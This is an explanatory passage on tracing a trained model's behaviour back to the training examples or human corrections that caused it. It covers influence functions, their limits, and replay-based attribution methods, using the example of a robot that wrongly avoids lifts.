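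Finding out what the person meant for hundreds of probes is probably a bigger obstacle to these tests than compute. Speck and Shepard had to train every model from scratch because they changed an early batch, but a correction comes at the end of training and needs only a few updates to a copy. Companies that train chatbots on user feedback may have run such tests without publishing them.

### Tracing an output back to an example

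Sometimes the engineers need to trace a behaviour back to the correction that caused it, such as when the robot has started refusing to enter lifts and any of several thousand past corrections could be responsible. Influence functions estimate how much an output would have changed if a particular example had been missing from the training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, credits Koh and Liang with adapting the technique to neural networks and notes that later researchers applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

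For a training example z and an output z′, the usual formula is

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the loss on the training example and L(z′) is the loss on the output. Without H⁻¹, this would be the inner product of two gradients, much like the tangent kernel. The matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the other training data only weakly constrains the parameters.

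In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. H is also far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it. The formula fits a critic that learns by bootstrapping even less well, because the critic's targets keep changing.

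Sindlinger and colleagues tested three such methods. They removed every sentence with a certain property from the training data and retrained small language models to identify outputs that depended on those sentences. They then checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores had the property. The share was as high as 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". It was at most 35% for facts about the world and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which an ordinary keyword search found every time.

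Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. In one test on facts, about two-thirds of the top results mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. An engineer who asked why the robot avoids lifts might similarly get every comment anyone had made about lifts.

Accuracy can also fall when many examples teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, one method's recall of the right documents fell from about 90% to below 10%. The recall of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. If people have corrected the robot at lifts fifty times, these methods may miss many of the corrections responsible.

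Part of the problem is that the usual loss gives very small gradients for tokens the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a token a probability of p, the gradient is 1 − p times what it would be under an alternative loss, the negative log-odds. At 99% probability, it is only 1% as large, so a correction becomes harder to trace as the model learns it better. Yu and colleagues switched to the negative log-odds and scored each document only by its most influential tokens, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

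Removing an influential example may not help. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence scores to pick the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the examples' answers changed the models' behaviour much more, and usually more than rewriting answers in random examples did. So if an old correction seems to have made the robot avoid lifts, adding "but lifts are fine" to it may work better than deleting it.

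Engineers can estimate an example's influence much more accurately if they can replay the whole training run exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence of every example by working backwards through each training step. They fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters repeatedly, leaving out a different random 1% of the data each time. Their predicted test losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier methods did no better than chance. However, they tested removing groups of examples, not one correction at a time.

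The method needs a separate backward pass through training for each output the engineers want to explain. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) estimate the influences on many outputs from fewer passes, but the largest language model they tested had only 92 million parameters. Checking estimates by retraining also takes a lot of computation, about 5,700 GPU-hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar.

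*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses influence functions to estimate how each human preference in the training data affects a reward model's performance on a small validation set. If experts supplied the validation set, these estimates can show which preferences agree with the experts' judgement. The robot's engineers could use a validation set of lifts it should enter, pick out the few corrections that seem most responsible for its refusals, and retrain a copy with one of them left out each time to see whether it uses the lifts again.
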